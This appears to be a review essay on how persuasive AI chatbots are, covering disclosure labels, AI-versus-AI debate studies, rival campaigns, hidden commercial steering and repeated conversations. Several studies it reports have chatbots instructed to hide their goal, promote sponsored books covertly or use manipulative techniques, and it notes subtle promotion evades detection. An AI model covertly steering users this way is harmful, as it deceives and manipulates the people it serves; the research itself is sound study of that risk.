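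In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared telling people that a chatbot is an AI with also telling them what it has been instructed to do. Their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy and hide that goal. It moved opinion by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as an AI. Nearly everyone recognised it as an AI anyway. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. On this evidence, that requirement would do little to make a chatbot less persuasive.

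Warnings may matter less when a conversation turns on evidence, since a similar warning made no clear difference in the dialogues with conspiracy believers.

### Two advisers and one listener

A stronger test would let the same person hear both sides. Researchers who study how people could supervise advanced AI have run experiments of this kind, but on questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, and in others, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the advisers before judging the claim again.

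The following shares, calculated from the published results, show how often people changed their answer.

| Who argued | Sessions in which the person changed their answer |
|---|---|
| One adviser, for the person's own answer | 14% |
| One adviser, against the person's answer | 60% |
| Two advisers, one on each side | 26% |

Adding an advocate for the person's own answer cut the rate at which people changed their answers by more than half. This is strong evidence that a chatbot's effect can shrink when it faces an opponent. It does not show how much of the effect remained, because some people change their answers for no particular reason, and no group judged a claim twice without an adviser to measure how often that happens.

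The two advisers used the same model, GPT-4o, but their effects did not fully cancel. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after debates, while it went from 61 to 60 per cent after sessions with one adviser. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Adding an opponent therefore reduced persuasion overall, and the remaining changes were more often towards the right answer.

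Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technological subjects. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate and went from 51 to 49 per cent after they heard from a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the five experiments with human judges had only 507 participants in total. In an earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people chose the wrong answer in 22 per cent of single-adviser sessions and 12 per cent of debates.

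These studies can't show whether two political chatbots would cancel each other out, because a question such as how high taxes should be has no agreed correct answer. An experiment on eating habits is closer in one respect, since it measured attitudes. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes group chats in which 480 Japanese participants talked to an AI that tried to persuade them. In one condition, a second AI objected to each of the persuader's statements, and attitudes changed less than without the second AI.

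A rebuttal can also come after the conversation, as when Costello and colleagues added corrections after an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory. With the standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points and left it 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. The correction also admitted the deception, so it attacked the source as well as the arguments.

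Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which the same voter talks to two opposed political chatbots, or to one chatbot and then to a human opponent. This is the largest gap in the evidence on how chatbots would perform in a contested campaign. To fill it, researchers would need four groups: one talks to chatbot A, one to chatbot B, one to both and one to neither. If the effects simply add together, then

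effect of both = effect of A + effect of B

where B's effect is negative. If A alone moves opinion by +9 points and B alone by −9, people who talk to both should end where they began. A result of +4 would mean that A keeps an advantage, perhaps because people heard A first and used its arguments against B. Researchers could check this by reversing the order for half of the group.

### When two campaigns would cancel

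Some argue that chatbots will cancel each other out because rival parties can use the same models. If the parties have equal access to the technology, reach equally many people and persuade them equally well, then r_A a_A equals r_B a_B and the net effect is zero. Each of these conditions can fail, as can a further condition about timing.

Unequal access to chatbots matters less if another method is as persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that a campaign advertisement of under a minute was about as persuasive as their chatbot, so a party without chatbots could answer with advertisements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models and humans, though results varied widely between studies. But newer models have been more persuasive than people in some tests. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,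 the AI moved opinion by about 13 points and ordinary people moved it by 4.7. If a party answered such a chatbot with an equal number of conversations by untrained volunteers, it would offset only a little over a third of the chatbot's effect.

Unlike ordinary campaigns, companies that run popular assistants can also change the instructions behind millions of conversations without having to persuade anyone to start one.

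This makes equal reach harder to achieve. Suppose the 3 per cent of American adults who asked chatbots how to vote all used one that favoured party A and moved them 5 points towards it, while party B had an equally persuasive chatbot that reached 1 per cent of adults. The net effect would be 0.03 × 5 − 0.01 × 5, or 0.10 points in A's favour, which is two thirds of the 0.15 points A would gain without an opponent.

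Even when two campaigns reach equal numbers of people, average opinion may stay the same while the two sides move further apart, if each campaign talks mainly to its own supporters. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Americans who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they already preferred became more favourable to that candidate.

The same experiment suggests that two sides using the same technology may not persuade equally well. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, while Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. If each candidate had half the voters and everyone talked only to the other side's chatbot, Harris would gain almost 1 point on average. The difference may reflect how much voters already knew about each candidate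 rather than how well the chatbots argued.

Evidence can also favour one side, as it did when Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to use only accurate arguments about conspiracy theories. If both sides keep to the truth, their persuasive effects are less likely to cancel out on a factual question than on one where each side has a reasonable case.

Even when two sides have equal reach and skill, the one that speaks last has an advantage because persuasive effects fade. If A's conversations take place a month before the vote and B's on the last day, then at the rate of decay found for policy opinions, about 60 per cent of B's effect is left after subtracting what remains of A's.

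Campaigns can plan for opposition. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two governing elites that pay to shift public opinion and can replace each other in power. Each wants to keep opinion close to an even split, because a majority is then cheap to win, but also wants to make its gains hard for the rival to reverse. Cheaper persuasion can therefore increase or reduce polarisation, depending on which aim is stronger. The model is theoretical and does not show which outcome is more likely.

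### Conversations without an opponent

A chatbot can meet as little opposition in ordinary life as in an experiment, or even less. A person may privately consult an assistant she trusts, without knowing that its owner is using it to steer her. Opponents don't know that there is anything to rebut, and she may return to the assistant the next day. These features could make its influence larger than an experiment suggests, but the evidence for some of them is much stronger than for others.

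Trust is the least certain of them. In the election and conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more tended to change their opinions more, but they may also differ from other people in many other ways. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a donation with an AI adviser or a human one, or to receive no advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it shared more facts, but donations did not differ between the groups.

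The evidence on hidden steering is better. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

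| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

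(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot had no clear effect by itself, so the effect came from active promotion. The subtle chatbot was harder to notice but less effective. It added about 21 percentage points to the 20 per cent expected by chance, while the chatbot that promoted books openly added 41. A company that wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept less influence.

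The labels barely reduced the effect, whereas the notice in the British experiment halved it, possibly because British participants had an opinion to defend. A reader who wants a good novel may not mind that a publisher paid to promote it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they let participants exchange their book for a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. However, choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and few people are already attached to a book they have not read.

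Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a chatbot with hidden goals on more consequential topics. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a hidden goal and, in some conversations, instructions to use manipulative techniques. The control group read cards that also favoured one option, so the studies compared talking to the model with reading one-sided information. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries.

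In many persuasion experiments, researchers already conceal the chatbot's goal, so the results need no increase to account for hidden steering in ordinary use. In the election experiments, however, researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. If the British result also applied to these experiments, a chatbot with a hidden goal could have had about twice the effect.

Nobody has directly tested whether persuasion lasts longer when opponents do not know about it, but the shopping results make this plausible. Only 22 per cent of people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported noticing any bias, and people who notice nothing have no reason to complain or look for another view. The correction that reversed conspiracy beliefs also depended on knowing which false claims the first AI had made, and a rival campaign does not have transcripts of private conversations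 to learn this from.

Opponents may not need to see a chatbot's conversations with voters to counter it. A party can make its usual case to all voters, including those whose assistant argued against it. Researchers and journalists can also ask an assistant the same questions as voters do and look for a pattern, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it found chatbots recommending two parties too often. Such tests would work less well if the company behind the assistant gave different users different instructions.

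An assistant might also influence people without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models on politics, marketing, mental health and requests for simple explanations. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of the human comments on the same questions, taken from Reddit, 63 per cent used at least one.

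This does not mean that nearly every reply changes someone's mind. The researchers counted logical arguments and encouragement as persuasive techniques, so an ordinary explanation could qualify. The users were also simulated, and an AI labelled the replies. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed, which is another reason not to treat a count of techniques as a measure of influence. An assistant that argues for different conclusions with different users can also affect many individuals without moving public opinion in any one direction.

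### Coming back to the same assistant

Repeated conversations could build up an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose each one moves opinion by a points and a share d of the accumulated effect survives until the next. After many conversations, the effect approaches

a ÷ (1 − d)

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect survives from one month to the next, monthly conversations would raise the effect to 14 points after the second and eventually to nearly 17. At that stage, it would fall to about 7 points just before each new conversation.

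The formula assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. On that assumption, if people talked often enough for 80 per cent of the effect to survive between conversations, the total would approach 50 points. The assumption is unlikely to hold, because earlier conversations are a form of pretreatment, and someone who has already heard an assistant's best arguments has less to learn from hearing them again.

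Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each participant kept the same topic and model. People who began with strong convictions rarely lost them, although participants often said the conversations had changed their views. Those who trusted language models more reported more change.

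The study is weak evidence that repetition has little effect. Participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so the first rating already included any effect of the first conversation. The researchers describe no control group that went without these conversations. During the first three exchanges, the website also suggested ways to challenge the model, including a reply that began by telling the model it was wrong. These suggestions may have made participants more resistant than people using an ordinary assistant. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited by the panel company completed all four sessions, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested.

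### Opposition inside and outside the conversation

An opponent can answer a chatbot during the conversation, or people can hear the other side later from friends, news or advertisements. Most experiments include neither kind of competition, but some include one.

| Study | Did anyone oppose the AI during the session? | Did people return to ordinary life before the final measurement? |
|---|---|---|
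| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Only through a warning beforehand | No |
| Orchinik and Rand | Only through a warning beforehand | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Only through a notice about its purpose | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, another AI in the debates | No |
| Costello and colleagues, promoting conspiracies | Yes, an AI correction afterwards | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | No, though one group saw labels and a warning | No |
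| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No |
| Carrillo and colleagues | No, but the website suggested challenges | Yes, for a week between sessions |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Some simulated users argued back | No people took part |

None of these studies could remove the influence of what participants had heard beforehand. For example, the chatbot faced no opponent in the dialogues that Costello and colleagues held days after the attacks on Trump and Kirk, but participants had been exposed to rumours all week.

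Someone who asks an assistant about a presidential election hears no immediate reply from the other party, but still encounters its supporters and advertisements elsewhere. If they ask about an unfamiliar ballot measure, they may hear little opposition inside or outside the conversation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a conversation moved Americans much further on the Massachusetts drug measure than on the choice between Harris and Trump. A biased assistant may therefore have its largest effects on questions that few campaigns or journalists cover, where its users are also less likely to hear anyone correct it.
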